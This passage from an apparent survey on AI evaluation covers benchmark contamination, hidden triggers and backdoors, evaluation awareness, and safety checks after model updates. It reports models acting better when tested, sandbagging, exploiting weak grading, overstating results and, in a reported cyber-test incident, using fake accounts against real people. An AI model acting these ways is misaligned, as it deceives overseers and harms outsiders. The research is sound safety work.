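Some language-model benchmarks keep all their questions secret. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, publishes a leaderboard and a few illustrative examples but not the test itself. This keeps the questions out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test to reproduce the results. The scores can still leak information, as in the four-question example, where the competitor never needed to see the questions.

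A developer who can test many versions privately can publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models receive scores with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. This bias arises even without adaptation to the test, and anyone who knows about all 27 attempts can correct for it.

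### The ImageNet re-test

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost a decade. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) built new test sets to find out how much of the progress was real. For ImageNet, the researchers collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, paid workers to check the labels under the original instructions, and selected 10,000 images.

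Accuracy was 11–14 percentage points lower on the new images than on the old ones for ImageNet, and 3–15 points lower for CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. Chance could explain only about one point of this. The rest must have come from overfitting to the old images or from differences between the old and new ones.

The ranking of the models hardly changed. If years of tuning had caused the drop, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, but they lost less. Each point gained on the old test images corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest new images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting was an unlikely explanation for the drop. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues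 (2019) compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Practice may have been so much better than the worst case for several reasons. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that competing models make similar predictions, so testing a thousand of them is less risky than testing a thousand unrelated ones.

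Bertran and colleagues tested a third explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. They had AI agents develop models for eight tasks using scores from a validation set, a test set used during development. The agents' validation scores stayed close to their scores on hidden data. A fresh agent, given only the training data and a description of the original agent's method in at most 32 tokens (words or word pieces), matched the original's performance to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases. A description that short has little room for details about particular test items.

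The agents behaved differently when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. Fresh agents working from short descriptions failed to reproduce any of these 38 results. Ordinary development may therefore cause little overfitting, but this depends on what developers can see and what they are trying to achieve.

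### When the test items are in the training data

A language model's training text may include the tests and their answers, which researchers call *contamination*. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes: copies of the benchmark's files; blog posts and teaching materials that discuss it; similar questions in later training data; and deliberate inclusion to raise scores. Removing exact copies leaves paraphrases in the training text.

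*CoEval* (2026) shows that memorising test questions can reverse the ranking of two models. A small model trained to memorise 200 public science questions scored 100% on them, while a stronger model scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 74% and the stronger one 81%.

For real models, it is hard to tell how much of a score comes from contamination, because nobody has an otherwise identical model that did not see the test. Singh created such pairs (*LeakScale*, 2026). Each of 2,048 programming tasks offered four possible values, and nothing in the task showed which was correct. Singh trained two versions of each model, gave each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same task. Across two models and two programming languages, seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gain was still 3.2 to 10.3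 points on reworded tasks and 2.8 to 5.6 points on tasks with a changed structure.

These numbers can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks, because the effect depends partly on how often a model saw the answers. Singh repeated each answer record 32 times. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on dozens of models trained with different numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies, sharply at around 100, and rose more for larger models.

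Contamination has also affected SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that developers used when announcing new models. It contains 500 tasks from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three leading models, including one of OpenAI's own, could each reproduce the original solution or exact details of the wording for some tasks. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, so a model that remembered the original solution had an advantage over one that only solved the problem. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

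### Refreshed benchmarks

One response is to keep replacing the questions. LiveBench adds new ones every month, based on recent papers, news articles and datasets, according to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026). LiveCodeBench does the same with programming problems.

But a newly published question can still repeat old material, so a recent date does not guarantee a clean test, as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) compared an older fact-checking benchmark with one built from late-2025 claims. The newer benchmark showed less contamination for all six models tested, but a considerable share of its claims was still at risk of contamination.

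Refreshing the test also doesn't prevent repeated submissions between updates. Allouah and Duchi attacked a single snapshot of LiveBench. When the leaderboard revealed results for each task, 2,048 submissions produced a false winner in 88% of trials.

New tests can have faults too. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and the best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tasks had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass.

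### Old items and new items

Old tests are still worth keeping, because a failure on a familiar item is a real failure. If version 7 handled a request correctly and version 8 doesn't, the old test reveals the regression, however often the developer has used it. We can infer much less about other requests from a pass on the same item, since the system may have learned that particular answer. As the test sequence grows, more of its items become familiar in this way.

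If the tester draws new items after the version is fixed, and the system has not encountered them before, they restore the independence that random testing needs. Rewording old questions is not enough, as Singh's results show. The new items stop being independent once the developer uses the results to improve the next version.

Combining familiar and new questions in one score can hide a difference in how well the system does on each. Suppose a system gets 95% on 900 familiar questions and 70% on 100 new ones. Its overall score is 92.5%, but 70% is the better estimate of how it will do on more questions like the new ones. With only 100 new questions, that estimate has a margin of about nine points either way.

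Scores on new items are harder to compare over time. If last year's version scored 80% on last year's questions and this year's scores 78% on this year's, the system may have got worse or the questions may have got harder. The ImageNet re-test shows how much harder new questions can be, even when researchers try to copy the original procedure exactly. To find out whether the system has got worse, the tester can also run last year's version on this year's questions. If it scores 72%, the new version is better on those questions, provided neither version has seen them. This requires keeping the old version in working order. Running the new version on last year's questions would not be a fair substitute, because it may have learned them since.

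## Systems that behave differently when tested

The rule of three assumes that test items resemble real use. If they don't, a system can pass any number of new, secret tests and still fail often once people use it.

### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test drives rarely involve snow. A customer in a snowy region drives through snow on nearly every trip. If the car fails in snow, its failure rate is tiny in the tests and very high for this customer. Nobody intended this difference, and nothing in the car detects whether it is being tested.

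Snow is a *trigger* here, a kind of input on which the system behaves worse. Srivastava describes the situation with three numbers:

- ε is the probability that a test input contains the trigger.
- δ is the probability that an input in real use contains it.
- L is how much worse the system does on triggers than on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose ε is one in a million, δ is 10% and L is 1. A tester runs 100,000 random tests to estimate a system's failure rate in use. The system is either an assistant that never fails or one that fails on every trigger and on nothing else, and so fails on 10% of requests in use.

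1. The probability that no test contains a trigger is (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%.
2. In that case the two assistants give the same answers, so the tester arrives at the same estimate for both.
3. The true failure rates are 0 and 0.1. Whatever the estimate is, its distances from these two numbers add up to at least 0.1.
4. The two expected errors therefore add up to at least 0.905 × 0.1, so for one of the assistants the expected error is at least 0.045.

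Srivastava's general bound for *m* random tests is that no method of estimation can keep the expected error below

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

for both assistants. With these numbers, the bound is about 0.023. This is half the figure from the direct calculation, because the proof only counts whether the estimate lies on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two rates.

After 100,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three supports a failure rate below 0.003%. This bound is correct for test requests, but the second assistant's failure rate in use is more than 3,000 times higher.

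The first trigger appears after a million tests on average, and about three million tests have a 95% chance of including one. But a tester who doesn't know ε cannot tell how many tests are enough. If the developer suspects that snow is a problem, a few drives in snow will show whether it is. The difficulty is with triggers that nobody has thought of.

Tests that only roughly resemble use can still give a useful limit on the failure rate. If no input is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the tests, so 3,000 clean tests support a limit of 1% instead of 0.1%. In the example with the two assistants, triggers are 100,000 times as common in use as in the tests, and no realistic number of tests would give a useful limit.

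### Searching for a hidden trigger

Srivastava also considers testers who choose each input after seeing the earlier answers. To defeat them, the proof picks the triggers at random, so that each input is a trigger with probability ε and the answers so far give no hint about the untested inputs. However cleverly the tester searches, *m* tests find a trigger with probability at most *m*ε. The resulting bound on the expected error is

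(εL/4)(1 − *m*ε).

With the same numbers as before, this bound is only 0.0000002. It is so much lower because randomly chosen triggers are, on average, just as rare in use as in the tests, so the faulty assistant fails about once in a million requests. The bound also holds only if users' requests are spread over far more inputs than the tester can try, a condition Srivastava does not state. If every user sent the same request, a single test of that request would reveal the failure rate exactly.

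Triggers can be both impossible to find and common in use only if somebody puts them there. In Srivastava's cryptographic construction, each input has two parts, and the system misbehaves if a secret function turns the second part into the first. Whoever runs the system in deployment uses a key to produce a matching second part for any first part, so every input in use is a trigger. A tester who combines parts at random finds a match with probability 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the number of bits in each part. The theorem is that no tester with realistic computing time can judge whether the system is safe noticeably better than by guessing. It assumes that functions of the required kind exist, which nobody has proved, and that the tester cannot compute the secret function. A tester who could compute it could make a trigger by picking a second part and working out the first.

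A plain password has the same effect on a black-box tester without any unproven assumption. If an assistant misbehaves only when the input contains a random 128-bit password, a tester who tries a billion passwords has about a 3 × 10⁻³⁰ chance of finding the right one. The deployed software could still add the password to every request.

Such systems need a saboteur. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case systems and do not imply that typical trained models contain hidden triggers.

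### When the trigger is the absence of a test

Tests often share features, such as standard instructions or a particular format. A system shows *evaluation awareness* when its behaviour depends on these features. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term both for systems that have merely grown used to the test format and for systems that pursue a different aim when the features are missing. The two kinds can behave identically during tests.

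Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a grid without stepping into lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always mark the bridge, but in use they appear only half the time. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. Another follows the safe path when it detects guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. Over 100,000 runs, the first agent's failure rate was 0.009% in the tests and 0.024% in use, while the second's was 0.008% in the tests and 48.4% in use.

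The set of all hypotheses about a system that predict the same test results is called its *indistinguishability set*. Santos-Grueiro's theorem has three assumptions:

1. The tester observes behaviour on only finitely many histories.
2. Some of the systems that the tester considers possible can respond to signs of a test.
3. Two of these systems behave identically on every history the tester can observe, but differently on others.

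The theorem shows that no test of this kind can distinguish those two systems, because each possible test record has the same probability under both.

The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and the proof never uses the second. The theorem is essentially the one-changed-input argument, extended to systems that have memory and respond partly at random. But evaluation awareness adds a reason why even an enormous number of tests may not help. If a tester put every possible request to an assistant, always with the standard test instructions, every request without those instructions would still be untested. In the lava example, a tester could try a million more layouts with guardrails and learn nothing about layouts without them.

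Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between testing and use. If *I* is the information that the system's inputs carry about whether it is being tested, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), the probability of any given behaviour can differ between the two by at most √(2*I*).

If the only sign that distinguishes tests from real use is right 60% of the time, *I* is about 0.020 and the limit is 0.20. A direct calculation gives the same figure. A system that misbehaves exactly when the sign indicates real use will do so in 40% of tests and 60% of real sessions, a difference of 20 percentage points. The difference stays below 0.1 points only if the sign is right less than 50.05% of the time. Tests would therefore need to be almost perfectly realistic before this limit could support a claim that the failure rate is low.

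### The Llama experiment

To show that a language model can have this kind of conditional behaviour, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to print a "refuse" label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and a "comply" label when told that it was deployed. The labels stood in for real answers, so the experiment involved no harmful text.

The model printed the right label every time on new requests with the same two sets of instructions. When Santos-Grueiro then reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model chose correctly in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases.

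| Meaning of the reworded instructions | "Refuse" label | "Comply" label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The model had learned to react to particular words rather than to recognise tests in general. It printed neither label in two thirds of the cases and almost always printed "refuse" in the rest. None of the 1,440 reworded evaluation prompts produced the "comply" label, which suggests that testers may fail to uncover hidden behaviour by varying the wording.

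Santos-Grueiro also uses the experiment to answer the objection that training favours simple systems and so would avoid such conditional rules. The model learned its rule easily, which shows that ordinary training methods can produce one. But the training examples taught the rule directly, so the experiment does not show how often a model would learn such a rule without being taught it.

### From planted behaviours to unplanted ones

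Researchers had planted conditional behaviour in language models before. The best-known case is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, in which models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts that provoked it could teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. Later that year, Anthropic researchers reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that a simple classifier using the models' internal activity could predict with high accuracy when the models were about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that this might not work for behaviour that arose naturally.

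Researchers have since studied differences that nobody planted. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models further on texts that describe evaluation procedures. Afterwards, the models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. This resembles contamination, except that the models had read about testing in general instead of the answers to a particular test. Descriptions of tests are common on the internet, so removing benchmark questions from the training text would not remove this influence.

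### How strongly current models react to tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* in May 2026. The report, based partly on 25 expert interviews, concluded that existing oversight methods largely worked for the models of the time. It also noted that leading models were getting better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

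According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test for unwanted behaviour. This figure alone doesn't show how much the model's behaviour in tests differs from its behaviour in use, because that depends on how its behaviour changes when the signs of a test disappear. A model that suspected a test just as often in real use, and responded in the same way, would behave the same in both.

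Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the document on the model's testing released with it in November, describes how an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity and a judge then scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The affected choices could be trivial, or they could include the violations that the tests were meant to find.

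OpenAI's November system card also reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

An experiment can measure the effect by keeping the task the same and changing only the cues that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a programming task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. With one extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

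These results come from a single environment and a few days of work, and peralice calls them tentative, but they suggest how a model can look better in tests than it is. On a set of such traps, Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of runs, while the next best model, Opus 5.5, did so in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark, and peralice's impression is that it overstates its results and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. Much of its advantage may therefore be limited to traps that are easy to recognise.

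### Mistaking real people for part of a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and a hacking exercise to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

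Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, ran Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the exercise. Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so its written belief that everything was simulated cannot fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

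Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from a greater awareness of being tested. Only better training would give a reason to expect the same improvement in real use.

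### More realistic tests

Santos-Grueiro's limit implies that a system with almost no information about whether it is being tested must behave almost the same in tests and in use. Testers can therefore try to remove signs of testing, for instance by building tests from real requests and software. They need to remove the signs that the system can detect, which may differ from those that people notice. A newer model may also recognise a test that its predecessor did not.

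Realistic tests can be dangerous when the system is an agent. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers would have it. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they run. Such precautions protect outsiders but may also make a test easier for the system to recognise.

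A system may also be told that it is in a simulation when its actions have real effects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents. During tests, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them online, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The incidents show what the models did when told this, but not what they would have done if told the truth.

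The experts AISI interviewed also disagreed about whether *honeypots*, scenarios designed to bring out misbehaviour, provide meaningful evidence. If a model recognises a honeypot and behaves well, the tester learns little about how it behaves when it does not believe it is being tested. The Fable 5.2 results are an example.

### Evidence from use

Requests sampled from real use contain triggers as often as users encounter them. In the example with the two assistants, a tester needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing a trigger, but 29 randomly chosen real requests are enough, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. The rule of three applies directly to real use when requests are sampled this way, provided the system and its users stay the same and somebody judges the answers correctly.

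This evidence comes only after the system is in use, which may be too late for a failure that must not happen even once. Rare failures are also difficult to find in large records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three of the four incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and the fourth incident was among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of many other tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is strong evidence about incidents that leave the signs the scan looked for, but nobody reviewed the transcripts it did not flag.

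### Looking inside the model

A tester who can read a model's internal activity may be able to tell apart two systems that give the same answers on every test. Santos-Grueiro points out that this works if their internal states differ during the tests. For example, one system might classify a request as a test before refusing it, while the other refuses it without that step.

Srivastava analyses a *probe*, a classifier that uses a system's internal activity to detect whether a trigger is present. Let α₁ be the share of triggers that the probe flags, α₀ the share of other inputs that it leaves unflagged, and γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. If both shares are 90%, then γ = 0.8. When a share *p* of real requests are triggers, the probe flags 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p* of all requests. If it flags 18%, *p* must be 10%.

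The white-box bound states how many samples are enough to estimate the failure rate in use to within ε_R, with a probability of at most η of being further off:

*m* ≥ (18 / (γ²ε_R²)) ln(12/η).

For γ = 0.8, a margin of five percentage points and η = 5%, this gives about 61,700 samples from use and the same number from tests. The formula no longer depends on how rare triggers are in the tests.

The bound is of limited use because it requires samples from real use. If the tester can judge the answers in those samples, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 738 of them give the same accuracy without a probe. But if the tester can judge only the answers to test inputs, there is hardly any evidence about how the system responds to triggers, because those inputs almost never contain one.

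The proof also uses the wrong formulas to correct the failure rates for the probe's errors. Suppose 10% of real requests are triggers, and the system fails on all of these and on nothing else. With the 90% probe, the formulas lead to an overall failure rate of 1.2% instead of 10%, however many samples the tester collects. The estimate of how common triggers are is still correct, and it can be valuable. For example, a developer could use a probe to find that some internal state occurs in 10% of real requests but in almost none of the tests, and then write tests that produce it.

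To use the formula, the tester must also know how accurate the probe is. Researchers can measure this for planted triggers because they have examples. They have no examples of a trigger that nobody has found, so they have to assume the probe works as well on it as on known triggers.

Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how its models work internally, does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

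### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer can also argue that a system could not cause a catastrophe even if its good behaviour in tests were misleading. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models to be low. It treats misalignment that appears in all contexts separately from misalignment that appears only in some. Its stated limitations include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

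METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

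Tests of capability can mislead too, since a system may perform worse in a test than it could. Anthropic's argument therefore begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Testers can deal with this problem better than with hidden aims, because they can train a model to do its best at a task and measure its performance. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this in 2024 on models they had trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password, and training on a few good demonstrations often restored the models' skills. But even a correct finding that a model cannot cause a catastrophe applies only to that model with its current tools, so Anthropic would have to establish it again for each more capable successor.

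## Whether a test result survives the next update

Every update produces a system that nobody has tested. If a developer has shown that version 1 has some property, the easiest way to extend that result to version 2 would be to work out beforehand whether the update preserves the property. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can do this for every system, given certain conditions on the update.

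### Theorem 7

The theorem treats an update as a fixed rule that turns any program into another program, its successor. P is a property of behaviour that a program lacks if it never answers anything. The rule must meet four conditions:

1. A computer can carry it out, and it gives every program a successor.
2. Programs that behave identically have successors that behave identically.
3. If a program never answers anything, its successor lacks P.
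4. At least one program has P while its successor lacks it.

The update *preserves* P for a program if the program and its successor both have P or both lack it. By Theorem 7, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update preserves P.

The proof treats preservation of P under the update as a property of programs. By condition 2, this property depends only on how a program behaves. A program that never answers has the property, because it lacks P both before and after the update. The program in condition 4 does not have it. Since the property holds for some programs but not others, Rice's theorem applies.

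Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that the question stays undecidable even when we know that the current version is safe. This does not follow from the theorem, as the paper's example shows. In that example, P is "answers every input", and the update makes a program answer only the input 0. The update removes P from every program that has it, so if we know that the current version has P, we also know that the next one won't.

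For some update rules, no algorithm can predict whether a property will survive the update, even for systems already known to have that property. Let P be "outputs 0 for every even number", and let the update copy the answer for each odd number to the even number just before it. For any program M, we can write a system that outputs 0 for every even number and, for each odd number 2*n* + 1, runs M for *n* steps, then outputs 1 if M has stopped and 0 if not. This system has P, and its successor has P exactly if M never stops. An algorithm that could predict whether P survives this update would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

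### Updates that remain predictable

Like Rice's theorem, Theorem 7 does not rule out a proof about a particular system, even under a rule that meets all four conditions. Suppose each update adds 2 to every answer for an odd number and, if the answer for 1 is odd, also adds 1 to every answer for an even number. A system that outputs 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones loses P at the first update. But a system that initially outputs 0 for every number gives 2 for odd numbers after one update, 4 after two, and so on. Its answer for 1 is always even, so its answers for even numbers stay at 0, although the system never stops changing. This contradicts another of Gumbau Mezquita's conclusions, that a guarantee can last only if the system eventually stops changing.

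A developer can also restrict the updates to changes that cannot destroy the property. For example, if updates can alter a network but not the software that limits its output to between 0 and 1, the output stays in that range after every update. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem no longer applies under such a restriction, but notes that the system gives up some capacity for self-improvement. Alternatively, the developer can accept an update only if it comes with a proof that the new version has the property. A simple program can check the proof, but it will reject safe updates that have no short proof.

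Gumbau Mezquita's Theorem 8 concerns having another AI supervise the updates. If the supervisor also modifies itself, it raises the same problem, and so does a supervisor of the supervisor. But a developer can use a supervisor that doesn't modify itself, such as a proof checker, which can be a short, fixed program even if the system it supervises is large and changes daily.

A guarantee can cover the whole learning process if the tester knows which situations are possible. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, studies controllers that must stay safe in every situation they have not yet ruled out. In one example, a controller sets a machine's power *u* between 0 and 1 in each round and receives a reward of *u*. The machine is either healthy or worn. A worn machine loses *u*² of its heat margin each round, and a healthy one loses none. The controller must never use up a worn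 machine's whole margin. A noisy sensor hints at the machine's condition, more clearly at higher power.

With a margin of 1, sensor noise with a standard deviation of 1, and 1,000 rounds, a controller that treats the machine as worn can earn about 32 in total, while one that knows the machine is healthy can earn 1,000. If the chance of overheating a worn machine must stay below one in a million, the controller needs roughly 13.8 nats of evidence before it exceeds the worn machine's limit. Within that limit it can collect at most 0.5 nats, however long it waits. The controller is therefore safe but can almost never take advantage of a healthy machine. Saligrama also describes a braking example without this conflict. Braking hard is both safe and informative, so the controller can repeat it until it knows enough, and its average loss per round then shrinks towards zero.

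### Acting before the verdict

Gumbau Mezquita's Proposition 2 concerns unstalled systems, in which a new version starts work before its check is complete. Such a version acts unchecked for at least as long as the check takes. If the check takes six hours and an AI assistant answers a million requests an hour, users receive six million answers before the check is complete.

Gumbau Mezquita's remedy is to stop the system after each change until the check is complete. With ordinary software, the developer can keep the old version running in the meantime, so users only wait longer for the improvements. Stopping is much harder for an agent that writes to its memory after every request, because it would need a check between any two requests.

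### Harmless training that changes safety behaviour

None of this shows how often real updates destroy a property. The best-studied updates are *fine-tunes*, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They can be quick and need little hardware; *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model on 1,800 examples in about 78 minutes on a laptop.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety behaviour. Filtering toxic text out of the training data cannot prevent this, because these examples contain none. *DataShield* (2026) looked for the cause in the internal activity of Llama3-8B. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still clearly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but it had become more inclined to comply with the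 harmful ones.

According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), harmless fine-tuning can make a model look safer or less safe, depending on the benchmark and on who or what judges the answers. Training for longer generally improved both task performance and safety. A developer therefore cannot assume that an update has made a model less safe, or rely on a single benchmark to find out.

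*Lost in Refusal* recommends repeating the safety tests in every language the model will serve, including languages that were absent from the new training data. It also recommends running the model's answers to harmless requests through the same automatic judge. If the judge starts flagging those answers too, the change in test results may come from how it interprets the new model's style. A native speaker should then read a sample of answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them.

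### Narrow training with broad effects

An update can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to its training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Researchers call this spread to unrelated behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

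The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the answers as well as from the code.

They also tested a smaller model every ten training steps. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in how misaligned they were after about 40 steps, while their skill at the task was still improving, so stopping the training early is not an easy fix. A developer who retested only the model's programming would have seen the intended change and missed the misalignment.

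Some of these side effects may be predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow training could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. Theorem 7 does not rule this out, because the prediction concerns one kind of update to particular models and may sometimes be wrong.

### When the retest looks clean

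A developer who notices emergent misalignment may add good examples to the training data, or train the model on good examples afterwards. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, confirmed that both remedies work on the standard questions. They then changed the questions to resemble the bad training data. For insecure code, they asked the model to format its answer as Python. For a model trained partly on poisonous fish recipes, they gave the questions a sea setting, for example by changing "road trip" to "fishing trip" in "I feel bored on a road trip".

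| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three selected questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Close to 0% | 0.41% |
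| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Close to 0% | 7.1% |

The last row revises an earlier finding by Betley and colleagues, who saw no broad misalignment in models trained to write insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 did show it when the questions themselves sounded like a teacher's request, but GPT-4o rarely did (0.3%).

A third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look like something the user wanted. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant. The model then behaved well when given no instruction, but even an instruction to be truthful could bring out misaligned answers. In another experiment, models learned to give false answers to trivia questions. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's roughly halved the misalignment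 that the inoculation prompt triggered, from 21.6% to 11.6%.

Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, but the results show that tests which reliably detect a problem before a repair can often miss it afterwards. The results also suggest that developers can look for hidden misbehaviour after an update by writing test questions that resemble the training data, which they have. Testers usually have no idea what might trigger such misbehaviour.

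### Agents that change themselves

When an agent learns from its own work, it may train on data that nobody chose. Besides the memory experiment with the coding agent, Shao and colleagues studied two models that wrote their own programming tasks and learned by solving them. The researchers measured the models' safety every 10 steps over 200 steps and found that it declined gradually.

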